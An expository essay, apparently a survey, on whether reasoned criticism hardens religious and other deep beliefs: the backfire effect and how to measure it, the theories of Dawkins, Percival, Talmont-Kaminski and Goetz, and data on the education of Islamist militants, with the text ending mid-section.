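# Does reasoned criticism harden religious and other deeply held beliefs?

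## What it would mean for criticism to harden a belief

Many people think that arguing with a believer only makes the belief stronger. On this view, a Christian who hears a case against the resurrection comes away surer that it happened, and a committed Marxist or an opponent of vaccines reacts to criticism in the same way. Social scientists have written about the possibility since at least 1944, when Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet noticed a few American voters who resented a campaign message and moved away from it. Guess and Coppock (2018) know of no earlier report, as they write in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Researchers now usually call this hardening of belief the backfire effect, though some call it "backlash" or the "boomerang effect".

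A well-known version concerns religion. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied a doomsday group in the 1950s. They wrote that a committed believer who meets undeniable contrary evidence will often come away "even more convinced of the truth of his beliefs than ever before". The political scientist Coppock (2021) quotes the passage in *Persuasion in Parallel* to dispute the general idea behind it. Full Fact's *Does the "backfire effect" exist—and does it matter for factcheckers?* describes how often people take the idea to mean that correcting a false claim is pointless or harmful.

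Popular accounts tend not to distinguish between keeping a belief and coming to hold it more strongly. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, complains about press coverage of a 2010 study he wrote with Jason Reifler, which found backfire in two of its five experiments. ABC News reported that when facts contradict our beliefs, "the facts are either ignored or twisted to support our positions". That description groups people who ignore a fact, and so believe what they did before, with people who twist it and may end up believing more.

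### Four outcomes on one scale

Suppose a researcher asks a group of believers how sure they are of a doctrine, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and they average 80. A coin toss decides whether each person reads an argument against the doctrine or something unrelated. Those who read the unrelated text are the control group, and they still average 80 when asked again.

If the people who read the argument now average 84, the argument has hardened their belief, meaning that the belief is stronger than it would have been without the criticism. The backfire effect is hardening caused by a correction or counterargument. If the readers average 80, they have shown resistance. If they average 76, the argument has weakened their belief, and whether that counts as ordinary updating or resistance depends on how good the argument was.

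Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, makes this last point exact. If the 80 is a probability of 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the doctrine. An argument based on a fact that is twice as likely if the doctrine is false as if it is true should halve those odds to 2 to 1, leaving the believer near 67. Someone who stops at 76 has moved the right way but not far enough, which is resistance. If the fact were only about a quarter likelier if the doctrine is false, 76 would be right. Experimenters can seldom quantify how much an argument against God should count, so they can detect a rise to 84 far more easily than they can judge whether a fall to 76 was large enough. Guess and Coppock point out that hardening is also compatible with Bayesian updating when people differ over how likely they would be to meet such evidence if their view were true.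 For example, a believer who expects the true faith to attract attacks can count an attack in its favour.

People easily mistake two effects related to resistance for backfire. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) distinguish backfire from the continued influence effect, where people keep using a false claim in their reasoning after a credible correction, and from belief regression, where they change their minds and then drift back. Through regression, a belief can survive years of refutation without growing stronger. For example, after Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans said he was born in the United States, but Nyhan reports that the figure had returned to its earlier level by 2012.

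Polarization requires two groups, such as believers who start at 80 and sceptics who start at 20. If both see the same evidence and the believers move to 84 and the sceptics to 16, the gap between them widens from 60 points to 68, and they have polarized. If both groups drop by four points, to 76 and 16, the gap stays at 60. Coppock calls this pattern persuasion in parallel and argues that it is the normal response to political arguments. A third possibility matters for interpreting the older studies. If the believers drop to 78 and the sceptics to 10, the gap is again 68, but everyone has moved in the direction of the argument. A widening gap is therefore poor evidence of hardening unless we also know which way each group moved.

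### Compared with what?

Criticism hardens a belief if it leaves a person holding that belief more strongly than they would have without the criticism, but nobody can observe what the same person would have believed otherwise. An earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019) illustrates this with a progressive woman whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving for a wall on the Mexican border. If he stays away, she rates her support for the wall at 2 out of 100, her support for other border spending at 20, and her liking for her uncle at 90. If he comes, the ratings are 1, 25 and 8. His tirade backfires on the wall by a single point, persuades her a little on border spending, and makes her furious. She would probably say afterwards that she had rejected everything he said, but she would be wrong about border spending, so anger at a critic is weak evidence of how the criticism affected the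 belief.

No one can observe the same person both with and without the criticism, so researchers randomly assign people to criticism or no criticism and compare the averages. Measuring the same believers before and after can mislead, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Researchers who select people with extreme answers will partly select people whose answers happened to be more extreme than usual that day. When asked again, these people will on average answer closer to the middle, an effect called regression to the mean.

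Its size depends on how closely a person's two answers agree when nothing has happened in between, expressed as a correlation *r*. With the same spread of scores on both occasions, and a roughly straight-line relation between them, the expected second score is

average + *r* × (first score − average).

Swire-Thompson and colleagues simulated a poor question, with *r* = 0.40, and a good one, with *r* = 0.85. If the population averages 50 on the poor question, sceptics who first answered 20 will average 50 + 0.40 × (20 − 50) = 38 the second time, even without reading an argument. If they also read an argument against the doctrine that lowers everyone's belief by ten points, they will average 28. A researcher without a control group would see a rise from 20 to 28 and report a backfire effect, even though the argument worked. Believers who first answered 80 would drift down to 62 without any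 argument, so a leaflet that had no effect would seem to have persuaded them. With the good question, they would drift only to 75.5.

Drift can also hide hardening. If the control group's average falls from 80 to 75 and the criticised group's falls only from 80 to 79, the criticism has hardened belief by four points, even though neither average rose.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports an example of this problem. The researchers asked 388 Americans to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, including the claim that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is mostly meat. About half the participants got a correction after each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. For the average claim, 13 percent of the corrected people raised their rating by two points or more,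 compared with 24 percent of the uncorrected people. Without the uncorrected group, the 13 percent would have looked like backfire, but ratings also rise without a correction, partly because people answer inconsistently and partly because a claim seems truer the second time they see it. The researchers recruited these two groups at different times instead of assigning people at random. They did randomize in a second experiment, with 532 people, and ratings again rose more often in the uncorrected group. In both experiments, the claims on which corrections seemed to backfire most tended to be those that uncorrected people rated least consistently.

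Random assignment yields only average effects, and an average fall can hide a minority who hardened. Suppose 100 believers all start with a score of 80. If 80 of them drop to 74 and the other 20 climb to 84, the average falls to 76, the same as if everyone had dropped four points. Guess and Coppock concede that an average fall therefore cannot prove that nobody hardened, although an average rise does prove that somebody did. They suggest checking whether answers are more spread out among the people who received the message, as they would be in this example. A wider spread is only partial evidence of hardening, because answers also spread out when an argument moves some people a lot and others hardly at all.

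Researchers can look instead at the people most likely to harden, such as the most devout. This is sensible if they name the group in advance. If they divide people up in enough ways afterwards, some group will seem to have hardened by chance. The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that reports of backfire from challenging people's worldviews came almost entirely from subgroups, and that these varied from study to study.

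### How large a change, and whether a questionnaire can show it

A four-point change is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's scores differ to begin with. Researchers therefore divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of scores, and call the result an effect size, often written *d*. If believers' scores have a standard deviation of 20, four points is an effect of 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to Coppock, an opinion article or a video advertisement typically shifts political attitudes by about 0.1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, a simple experiment needs roughly 1,570 people in each group, though fewer will do if the researchers also measure belief beforehand. A finding of "no effect" in a study of a hundred churchgoers is therefore weak evidence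 that there is none.

Hardening is also difficult to measure in strong believers, because many are already at the top of the scale. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. The average was 97, and 71 percent chose the maximum. With ratings this high, the scale can show a loss of certainty but almost no gain, which is called a ceiling effect. In one comparison, people who read arguments on both sides ended 0.88 points less certain than people who read only supporting ones, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. This is only mild evidence against hardening, because of the ceiling and because the comparison group had read supporting arguments instead of nothing. In later experiments, Velez and Liu used longer sets of questions that left more room at the top, including one about people's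 readiness to defend their position, and they detected hardening only after vitriolic attacks. A survey that asks devout Muslims or Christians whether God exists would have the same ceiling.

Participants also guess what an experiment is for. A demand effect occurs when they give the answer they think the experimenter wants, which after a correction is usually "I believe it less now". Demand effects would therefore usually exaggerate persuasion and hide backfire. In one experiment on how people revise their memories, cited by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, nearly all participants worked out the topic. Religious questions could produce the opposite effect, since a churchgoer who suspects the psychologist of testing her faith might rate her belief at 100 to make a point. Political scientists call this expressive responding and have tried to reduce it by paying for correct answers. The payments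 usually narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, but Nyhan cautions that the reason is unclear, since people may think harder or guess differently for money. Researchers can't use this method to study belief in God, because they can't establish which answer is correct.

### Three meanings of "reasoning about a belief"

People who say that reasoning entrenches belief may mean different things by "reasoning". They may mean hearing someone else's criticism, as in all the examples so far. They may mean reflection, when a person stops to think about what he believes without being given a new argument. Or they may mean skill, which is how well someone reasons in general. Psychologists often measure skill with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

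Evidence about criticism, prompts to reflect, or reasoning skill does not carry over to the other two. Experimenters can randomly assign criticism or a prompt to reflect, and so learn what each causes, but they cannot randomly assign reasoning skill. If skilled reasoners turn out to be less religious, or more extreme, their schooling or upbringing might explain it. Such a finding also describes how strongly people believe at one moment, so it does not show whether their beliefs have hardened over time.

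The three could well have different effects. A trained theologian may fend off a critic more easily than a casual churchgoer does, and may still lose confidence when thinking alone. In the studies that Nyhan reviews, reflection and skill both went with less belief in false news headlines. People encouraged to deliberate believed fewer of them than people who answered at once, and people who did worse on the reflection test rated them as more accurate. Nyhan doubts that this settles the matter for beliefs people care about, because people may put their effort into avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. Few people have much at stake in a headline, whereas a religion can involve a person's family, habits and hopes of an afterlife.

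Writers on religion have also used the language of immunity, in two opposite ways. Those who follow the biologist Richard Dawkins in treating religions as sets of memes, ideas that spread as people copy them from one another, describe defences that protect a religion against reason. In the essay *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, Goetz instead describes defences that protect a culture against its own religion, and argues that reason can break them down.

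## Arguments that religions are protected against criticism

The best-known explanation of why reason has so little effect on religion is an analogy with computer viruses. In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) argued that any virus needs machinery that copies information accurately and follows the instructions in it. Cells do both with DNA, and computers do both with programs. Dawkins argued that human brains do both well enough for ideas to spread in the same way, and that children are especially susceptible because they have so much to learn from adults. As evidence of accurate copying, he noted that children pick up regional accents so exactly that a New Yorker can tell a Bronx accent from a Brooklyn one. As evidence of obedience, he noted that most children take up their parents' religion, including its instructions to genuflect or to bow towards Mecca.

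The next step applies Darwinian selection to ideas. Ideas vary, and those that people pass on most often become common whether or not they are true. Ideas that help each other spread also tend to be passed on together, as in Roman Catholicism. A doctrine with little evidence spreads more easily if its believers also think that believing without evidence is admirable. Dawkins called this second idea a "sidekick" of faith. Once someone accepts it, he wrote, "it automatically undermines opposition to itself", because a critic who objects that there is no evidence is describing something the believer is proud of.

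Dawkins then listed the symptoms of infection in the style of a medical textbook. The patient has a deep conviction that is not based on evidence or reason. He regards strong faith as a virtue, perhaps a greater one the less evidence there is. He also thinks that mystery is good in itself and that people should enjoy mysteries instead of solving them. Dawkins's example is transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that the whole substance of the communion wine becomes the blood of Christ while it still looks and tastes like wine. A Catholic who can make no sense of this can call it a mystery, and then the difficulty no longer counts against the doctrine. The patient may also be hostile to rival faiths, to people who leave and to scientific reasoning. His faith tends to match his parents' or, failing that, a powerful preacher's, and it may involve feelings close to sexual love.

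In one passage, Dawkins comes close to predicting that criticism will harden belief. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a handicap that only a strong bird could survive with, and Dawkins, following a suggestion by Helena Cronin, asked whether believers similarly show their devotion by believing things that are hard to believe. He quoted a rabbi who said that refraining from murder is too easy to prove much about one's obedience to God, whereas keeping dietary laws that come without a reason is a real test. If believers think like this, a critic who shows that a doctrine is absurd makes it a better test of faith. In the Mother Jones interview *Religion Is a Virus*, Dawkins said that a religion may also be defended by a warning to children that they will one day meet people with remarkably plausible arguments against it.

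The Darwinian argument alone supports a weaker conclusion. A doctrine can survive criticism if believers keep it, or give it up more slowly than new believers take it up, even if no one becomes surer after hearing an objection. The inheritance of religion from parents concerns how people came to believe, so it does not show how they respond to arguments. Dawkins himself ended with the example of the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who became a Catholic priest but renounced his orders when he could no longer tolerate the contradictions in Catholic belief. Dawkins said this took three decades.

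Scholars have shown little enthusiasm for the virus theory. Hofhuis and Boudry, in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, concede that the academic future of the selfish meme looks "increasingly bleak", though they defend a version of it. In *Why mind viruses are real*, Boudry sets out and partly accepts the usual complaints that the metaphor only redescribes the familiar fact that people learn ideas from each other, that it portrays them as gullible victims, and that everyone diagnoses the virus in their opponents. In *Parasites of the mind* (2018), Boudry and Hofhuis limit the claim to certain systems of false belief that harm the people who hold them, and use the witchcraft beliefs of early modern Europe as their test case. On this narrower view, whether a given religion is a parasite has to be determined case by case.

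### Saving a doctrine by reinterpreting it

Decades before Dawkins, the philosopher Karl Popper described how people save a theory from refutation by reinterpreting the theory or the evidence so that the two no longer conflict. He called this an immunizing stratagem. The philosopher Ray Percival noticed that some of the symptoms Dawkins describes fit Popper's account. In *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, he gives the example of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had predicted that the world would end in 1914. When it did not, they took the prediction to mean that Jesus Christ had been crowned in heaven that year, which nobody on earth could check.

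Popper distinguished this from a reinforced dogmatism, a doctrine that disarms criticism in advance. Percival's example is the early Christian writer Tertullian, who held that something was certain because it was impossible. A critic normally tries to show that a theory contradicts the facts or itself, and a person who agreed with Tertullian would count either result in the theory's favour.

A reinterpretation could strengthen a belief as well as preserve it. A Witness who accepts the new reading of 1914 sees the prophecy as fulfilled, and she may trust the organisation more than she did in 1913. But she may also remember what she used to expect, and trust the organisation less. Popper's analysis concerns the logic of theories, so it doesn't show which of these happens more often.

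### Beliefs that do not need to be true

Dawkins treated resistance to evidence as a trait that helps an idea spread. Talmont-Kaminski (2013), in *For God and Country, Not Necessarily for Truth*, explains it by how the belief benefits a group. He imagines people hunting a stag. Their beliefs about where the stag is must be roughly right, or they will go hungry. They must also believe something that makes them cooperate, for example that the chieftain will punish anyone who slacks. The hunt can succeed even if the chieftain would have done nothing, because only the belief affects how they behave. Talmont-Kaminski calls the function of such a belief nonalethic, meaning that the belief serves that function equally well whether or not it is true.

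The belief still has a weakness, because people will not act on it for long unless they think it is true. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett had argued that false beliefs are therefore too unstable to serve a lasting purpose. Talmont-Kaminski replies that false beliefs can last if something protects them from counterevidence, and he describes three forms of protection. The claim may be vague, or about distant places and times. People may lack the means to investigate it. Or investigating it may be socially unacceptable, as when questioning a sacred doctrine amounts to leaving the community. He thinks this protection can arise without anyone planning it, because groups whose beliefs held them together would have outcompeted other groups and spread their beliefs.

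Vagueness can protect a claim from criticism, but people tend to forget claims that make no difference to their lives. Talmont-Kaminski thinks religions have dealt with this problem better than secular ideologies. People could see that communism had not produced a workers' utopia, but they have no way to check whether heaven awaits. Ideas about gods and spirits also appeal to ordinary habits of thought, so people remember them even when they can't test them. The Catholic Church can also benefit from the enthusiasm for miraculous cures at Lourdes without making its central doctrines depend on any one cure.

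If Talmont-Kaminski is right, these beliefs need protection because evidence can damage them. He rejects the idea that people ignore evidence altogether. He expects that when evidence reaches them, believers will often strengthen their commitment at first and reinterpret the claim later. He bases the first reaction on Festinger and his colleagues' work on the 1950s doomsday group, so his account is not independent support for the idea that criticism hardens belief.

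The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen went further and questioned whether religious people believe their doctrines in the way they believe that there is milk in the fridge. In *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014), he argued that a factual belief guides a person in every setting, governs what else she infers, and changes in response to contrary evidence whether or not she wants it to. He argued that religious credence, his term for the other attitude, guides people mainly in religious settings and does not respond to evidence in this way. He drew on research among the Vezo of Madagascar, who were more likely to say that a dead man's mind still worked after hearing a story about his tomb than after hearing one about his corpse.

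Neil Levy replied in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017) that ordinary factual beliefs also vary with the setting and withstand evidence, so these features cannot distinguish religious belief as a separate attitude. If Van Leeuwen is right, a Christian who rates her certainty at 100 on a questionnaire may be expressing loyalty to her church, and a rise in such ratings after criticism might show stronger loyalty without any change in what believers expect to happen. Levy's view implies that her stubbornness needs the same kind of explanation as stubbornness about politics or medicine.

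### Percival's reply

Percival's book *The Myth of the Closed Mind* (2012) is the most thorough attack on the idea that beliefs can be immune to criticism. It argues that no influential religion or ideology can shut out criticism for good. Percival starts from the observation that people do not choose their beliefs. Nobody can decide to believe that the moon is made of cheese, and for the same reason nobody can decide to be unmoved by an argument whose force they have grasped. They can refuse to listen, or say that their belief rests on faith, but Percival regards this appeal to faith as a voluntary show of loyalty and partly as a bluff to discourage critics. Like Van Leeuwen, he separates loyalty from belief, but he thinks that beneath the loyalty there is an ordinary belief that evidence can affect.

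Percival argues that each of the supposed protections has a drawback. An immunizing stratagem changes the doctrine it is meant to save. The Witnesses who said that Christ had been crowned in heaven had given up the prediction that the world would end in 1914, and new recruits learned the new version. A doctrine can also become so vague that it has little to offer a convert. Percival compares the claim that all cyclists live longer than non-cyclists with the claim that all non-smoking cyclists do. The narrower claim is harder to refute but less informative, and Percival thinks that people are curious and prefer to know more. A leader who wants to spread a doctrine therefore has to choose between answering criticism, which ends up altering the doctrine, and ignoring it, which loses believers. Isolating the followers does not solve the problem. Jim Jones took his to the jungle of Guyana, where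 about nine hundred of them died in 1978, and his church died out.

Percival also thinks that truth and logic help ideas to spread. A true claim spreads more easily because people keep coming across evidence for it. Medieval Islamic philosophers worked for centuries to reconcile Aristotle with the Quran, which would have been a waste of effort if believers did not mind contradictions. Even a child thinks about a doctrine instead of just copying it. When Percival's aunt told him that God is everywhere, he asked whether God was in an empty field they were passing. He also argues that reasons can change a belief acquired without them, just as a traveller who chose a road by tossing a coin can turn back on learning that it leads the wrong way.

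Percival argues against Dawkins that if blind faith made a doctrine invulnerable, the first religion to exploit it would have taken over every susceptible mind, and no one would convert from one religion to another. Dawkins had also suggested that the idea of hellfire perpetuates itself because it is so frightening. But belief in hell fell in the United States from 71 percent in 2001 to 59 percent in 2008, and Percival reports that the main reason people give for dropping it is that eternal torture would be unjust.

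Some of this evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites Eileen Barker's finding that at least 61 percent of the people who joined the Unification Church in one four-month period of 1978 had left within two and a half years. He also cites a figure of 36,638 expulsions by the Jehovah's Witnesses in 1985. But people leave religious groups, or are expelled from them, for many reasons besides arguments. The figures do show that a movement can last, and even grow, while members come and go, so its survival is weak evidence of how firmly any of them believes.

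The claim that a religion loses converts by protecting its doctrines from criticism is also disputable. If Talmont-Kaminski is right that people find supernatural ideas attractive even when they can't test them, religions can be vaguer than Percival's example of the cyclists suggests and still attract converts. A change of doctrine that matters a great deal to a logician may also hardly matter to a believer. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, can give up the original prediction about 1914 and remain just as sure that God guides the organisation that made it.

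Even if Percival's argument succeeds, it does not rule out hardening. He grants that some individuals may be impervious to criticism, that resistance is real but a matter of degree, and that people often need years to take in an objection. He defends wishful thinking as a way of holding on to an important belief long enough to check it again. He also accepts Festinger and his colleagues' view that contrary evidence can deepen conviction, because they add that enough of it eventually makes people give the belief up. A believer whose conviction rose from 80 to 84 after the first failed prophecy and dropped to 30 after the fourth would fit his theory. He does deny that criticism can fail forever against a doctrine that people are trying to spread, though he admits that no single observation could refute him.

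### The quarrel over the New Atheists

In the 2000s, Dawkins, Sam Harris and several others, whom journalists called the New Atheists, published bestselling attacks on religion. Some fellow unbelievers, including the science journalist Chris Mooney, thought the attacks were doing harm. In *Unscientific America* (2009), Mooney and Sheril Kirshenbaum objected in particular to the biologist PZ Myers, who had put a nail through a communion wafer and shown the result on his blog. Mooney also argued that harsh criticism puts believers on the defensive, which shuts down the rational evaluation that the critic is asking for.

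Mooney's claim is about the critic's manner, whereas Dawkins's is about the doctrine's content. If Mooney is right, the same argument could fail as ridicule and succeed as a polite question. Velez and Liu's experiments on political attitudes give him some support, because only vitriolic attacks hardened people's attitudes, though the experiments did not concern religion.

Myers would not soften his tone. He held that religious claims deserve the same treatment as any other claim that scientists think false, including ridicule. Someone can hold that view while accepting that ridicule persuades few believers, so an experiment could not settle the whole dispute. Harris answered Mooney more directly in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He found the advice condescending because it assumes that religious people can't cope with arguments and satire that they would cope with on any other subject. This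 is an odd position for Harris, who had earlier written, in a passage that Percival quotes, that certain beliefs put people "beyond the reach of every peaceful means of persuasion". Perhaps he meant only a violent minority, but he also described religious faith in general as a point beyond which rational discourse is impossible.

To get around this problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, asked in the essay *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009) what one could teach students, without ever mentioning religion, that would lead them to give up their religion. He saw religion as a symptom of poor reasoning in general, and thought that removing the symptom would leave the cause in place. He imagined surveying the students five years later and comparing them with a control group. A teacher who even hinted at religion would spoil the experiment.

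This would avoid the defensiveness that worried Mooney, but students would have to apply what they had learned to their own religion unprompted, and many people don't. Robert Aumann, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on game theory, is an Orthodox Jew. Critics of religion would say he compartmentalizes, holding a belief without drawing its consequences for the rest of his thought. Aumann might say that he has drawn the consequences and that they don't conflict with his faith.

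### What each side should expect from an experiment

Suppose again that researchers give an argument against a doctrine to believers whose confidence in the doctrine averages 80 out of 100. Dawkins's account implies that the average will stay near 80. Any increase should be among those who already thought it virtuous to believe without evidence, so the researchers would have to ask about that beforehand. Percival should expect the average to fall if the argument is sound and the readers understand it, though perhaps only after some time or several arguments. Researchers have since run a very direct test by giving Dawkins's own arguments to students.

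Researchers who asked only one question about belief in God would miss an immunizing stratagem. Believers might give up a specific claim, such as a date or a miracle, while their confidence in the general doctrine stays at 80, or they might keep the words and change what they mean by them. To detect this, researchers have to ask about both the specific claim and the general doctrine. Some have tested whether people retreat to untestable claims when facts threaten their beliefs.

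Talmont-Kaminski's theory implies that laboratory experiments may not show how belief responds to criticism elsewhere. If religions survive largely because believers seldom meet good objections, or would suffer socially for taking them seriously, an experimenter who presents an objection in private removes much of that protection. Belief could then weaken in the experiment but persist in church. Van Leeuwen would also expect the setting to matter, and would expect the quality of the evidence to matter less than it does for factual beliefs. Levy would expect no such difference between religious beliefs and secular ones that people hold for similar reasons and with similar confidence.

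Researchers could test Mooney's claim by giving some believers a courteous version of an argument and others an insulting version with the same content. Mooney should expect the insulting version to persuade fewer people, and perhaps to push some above 80, while Harris should expect it to persuade about as many. Testing Yudkowsky's proposal would take a longer study, in which researchers randomly assign some students to a course in reasoning and nobody mentions God until the survey at the end. Belief will be lower among the students who took the course if he is right, but the same or higher if skill in reasoning mainly helps people defend what they already think.

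## The argument that reasoning from within makes a religion more extreme

A course in reasoning could also lead students to keep their religion and obey more of it, which would be a third effect. Phil Goetz explained how this might happen in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, published in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. In his account, a believer reasons from what she already accepts, with no critic involved, and her religion comes to govern more of what she thinks and does.

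Goetz had been reading *The Year of Living Biblically*, in which A. J. Jacobs spends a year trying to obey every commandment in the Bible. It is now impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow many of the rules, such as those about wearing tassels, stoning adulterers and refusing fruit from a tree less than five years old. Goetz noticed that a third to a half of Americans call the Bible the word of God, but few of them seem to mind breaking these rules. He thinks this is because people who grow up in a religion learn to set aside, explain away or forget its inconvenient parts, and their community tacitly agrees on which parts members may ignore.

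Dawkins's virus protects itself against reason, but in Goetz's essay the surrounding culture has the immune system, and its antibodies are the habits that stop people from acting on dangerous doctrines. Goetz suspects that cultures acquire these habits because less zealous individuals do better over the generations. The habits are often illogical. For example, a woman may believe that God wrote a book but ignore half of its commands, and this inconsistency keeps her from obeying the command to stone people. If she learns to reason consistently, she may stop ignoring those commands while still believing that God wrote the book.

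Goetz thinks the same thing happens with secular ideals. Americans long said they believed that all people are equal while keeping slaves and denying the vote to women and to men without property. This example fits his theory but not his medical metaphor, because the Americans who lost those blind spots became abolitionists and suffragists. Someone who takes a doctrine more seriously than her neighbours do will look extreme to them, but whether she does harm depends on the doctrine.

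### What consistency requires

Goetz's believer need not become any surer of her central doctrine. Suppose she gives a probability of 90 percent to the claim that the Bible is God's word. She also thinks that, if it is, there is a 90 percent chance that lending money at interest is wrong, since the Old Testament forbids it. But she has a savings account, and if someone asks her directly, she puts the chance that interest is wrong at 5 percent. The laws of probability require that

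P(interest is wrong) ≥ P(the Bible is God's word) × P(interest is wrong, if the Bible is God's word).

The right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so her three numbers conflict. She can raise the 5 percent to at least 81 and close the account, as Goetz fears. She can keep the 5 percent and lower her confidence in the Bible to less than 6 percent. Or she can decide that even a Bible written by God probably doesn't forbid interest today. These solutions are equally logical, so Goetz's argument depends on the psychological claim that some people who notice such a conflict will keep the doctrine and change their lives.

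Religious communities have often chosen to reinterpret their rules. One reader of Goetz's essay replied that, according to the Catholic Church, the death and resurrection of Jesus freed people from the Jewish law. Another pointed out that Orthodox Jews, who do try to keep that law, have worked out limits to it. They wear the tassels on particular garments, apply the rule about young trees fully only in Israel, and hold that nobody can stone an adulterer unless the Temple stands and some nearly impossible conditions are met. These believers have made their rules milder by reasoning about them at length. A third reader objected that Christians still cite Old Testament commandments when it suits them, so some of the inconsistency is real.

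People may also not need special defences to avoid the consequences of what they believe. Critics might say that Aumann compartmentalizes, and LessWrong's reference page *Compartmentalization* gives the similar example of a religious scientist who doesn't think scientifically outside the laboratory. *Compartmentalization as a passive phenomenon* (Kaj Sotala, 2010) suggests that compartmentalization is the mind's natural state and that connecting beliefs takes effort. His example is a quiz question about whether a pen dropped on the moon would float or fall. The answer was not obvious to him at first, though he had no motive to avoid it.

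If Sotala is right, believers should overlook harmless or pleasant consequences of their religion about as often as dangerous or inconvenient ones. Goetz's theory implies that they overlook the dangerous and inconvenient ones more often, because their culture has taught them to ignore those.

Other contributors to LessWrong have compared such doctrines to toxic waste, which is safe only while it stays in its container. They did not conclude that people should stop connecting their beliefs, because science depends on doing so. In the nineteenth century, physicists calculated that the sun could be no more than about 20 million years old, while geologists thought the earth was at least 300 million. Scientists compared the two figures and knew that something was wrong. The physicists turned out to be missing a source of energy, so in this case consistency exposed a false belief instead of extending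 it.

### Converts and missionaries

Goetz's first piece of evidence is that people who convert to a religion after about age 20 are generally more zealous than people who grew up in it. He gives no figures, but many readers will recognise the pattern. He thinks converts lack the antibodies that other members acquired as children. A reader of the essay offered a simpler explanation, that changing religion as an adult is a drastic step and mostly appeals to people who are already highly motivated. Converts would then be more zealous from the first day, even if growing up in a religion gave no protection.

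Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following people from before their conversion, to see whether future converts were already unusually intense about their earlier commitments. They could also study people who convert to marry, who have a reason for joining besides zeal. If these converts also came to follow rules that lifelong members ignore, Goetz's explanation would be more plausible.

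His second piece of evidence comes from missionaries he heard as a child. They described new converts in remote places who read the Bible for the first time and then refused to be taught by women, made everyone in the village confess their sins to each other, or expected God to cure their diseases. The audience laughed at the converts' naivety, but Goetz half suspected that they were just believing what the book said. But missionaries are likely to repeat their strangest stories, and Goetz had no count of the converts who behaved like ordinary churchgoers. Some of the converts may also have been following older local customs about women or healing.

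Even if the stories are typical, they are about converts who had never learned which passages to skip, and they don't show that these converts reasoned more carefully than the missionaries. Goetz needs evidence about people who had learned to skip the passages, then reasoned about them and stopped skipping them as a result.

### Terrorists who went to college

Goetz used Islamist terrorism as an example. He proposed that radical Islam is a Westernized form of Islam that arises when students from Muslim countries learn at Western colleges to follow ideas to their logical conclusions and then apply this habit to the Koran. He wrote that over half of 75 Muslim terrorists had gone to a Western college and only 9 percent had attended a madrassa, a Muslim religious school.

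He misremembered the figures. His source, Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey's New York Times article *The Madrassa Myth* (2005), reports that 53 percent of the terrorists had attended a college of any kind, in any country. Nine people, or 12 percent, had attended a madrassa, and all nine took part in the 2002 Bali bombings. *The Madrassa Scapegoat* (Bergen and Pandey, 2006), a fuller version, gives the figure he needed. Of 79 people behind five attacks, 54 percent had some college education but only 27 percent had studied in the West. Bergen and Pandey could not establish the education of about a fifth of the group.

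To judge whether 27 percent is high, we need to know what share of similar people who never became terrorists also studied in the West. If 5 percent did, Western-educated people were about seven times as likely as others to join these plots. If 25 percent did, they were only slightly more likely. We can't calculate that share from a sample made up only of terrorists. Goetz was surely right that few Muslims worldwide attend Western colleges, but the London bombers of 2005 lived in England, where attending a Western college is ordinary. Bergen and Pandey also chose to study attacks on Western targets, and people who know a Western country and its language are better able to carry those out.

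Even a strong association would not show what caused it. Bergen and Pandey thought large attacks require technical skill, and they cited Marc Sageman's view that foreign students in the West may turn to militant Islam because they feel alienated. The subjects the attackers studied also don't suggest a shared training in logic. One of the London bombers had studied child care and another sports science, while Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had studied urban planning in Hamburg.

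### Engineers in extremist groups

Later research used a larger sample and proper comparisons. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found information about the education of 284, of whom 196 had been to university. At least 37 of the 284 (13 percent) had studied in the West, far below the majority that Goetz described.

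Of the 178 militants whose subject of study was known, 78 were engineers, or 44 percent. Engineers made up about 18 percent of male students in the militants' home countries, so the odds that a university-educated militant was an engineer were about three and a half times what one would expect. Gambetta and Hertog also looked at Islamists living in the West and at extremists of other kinds.

| Group | People with known subject | Engineers |
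|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists, Muslim world | 178 | 78 (44%) |
| Violent Islamists, Western countries | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Saudi militants, from two samples | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| German and Austrian far right | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| Italian far left | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| German Red Army Faction | 17 | 0 |

Gambetta and Hertog considered four possible explanations. Engineers might have recruited their friends from engineering faculties, but this can't easily explain why engineers were so common in groups that arose independently in several regions. The groups might have wanted technical skills, as Bergen and Pandey supposed, but Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that groups chose recruits for those skills. Most attacks used simple technology, a few specialists could make the bombs, and many engineers in Hamas held management posts.

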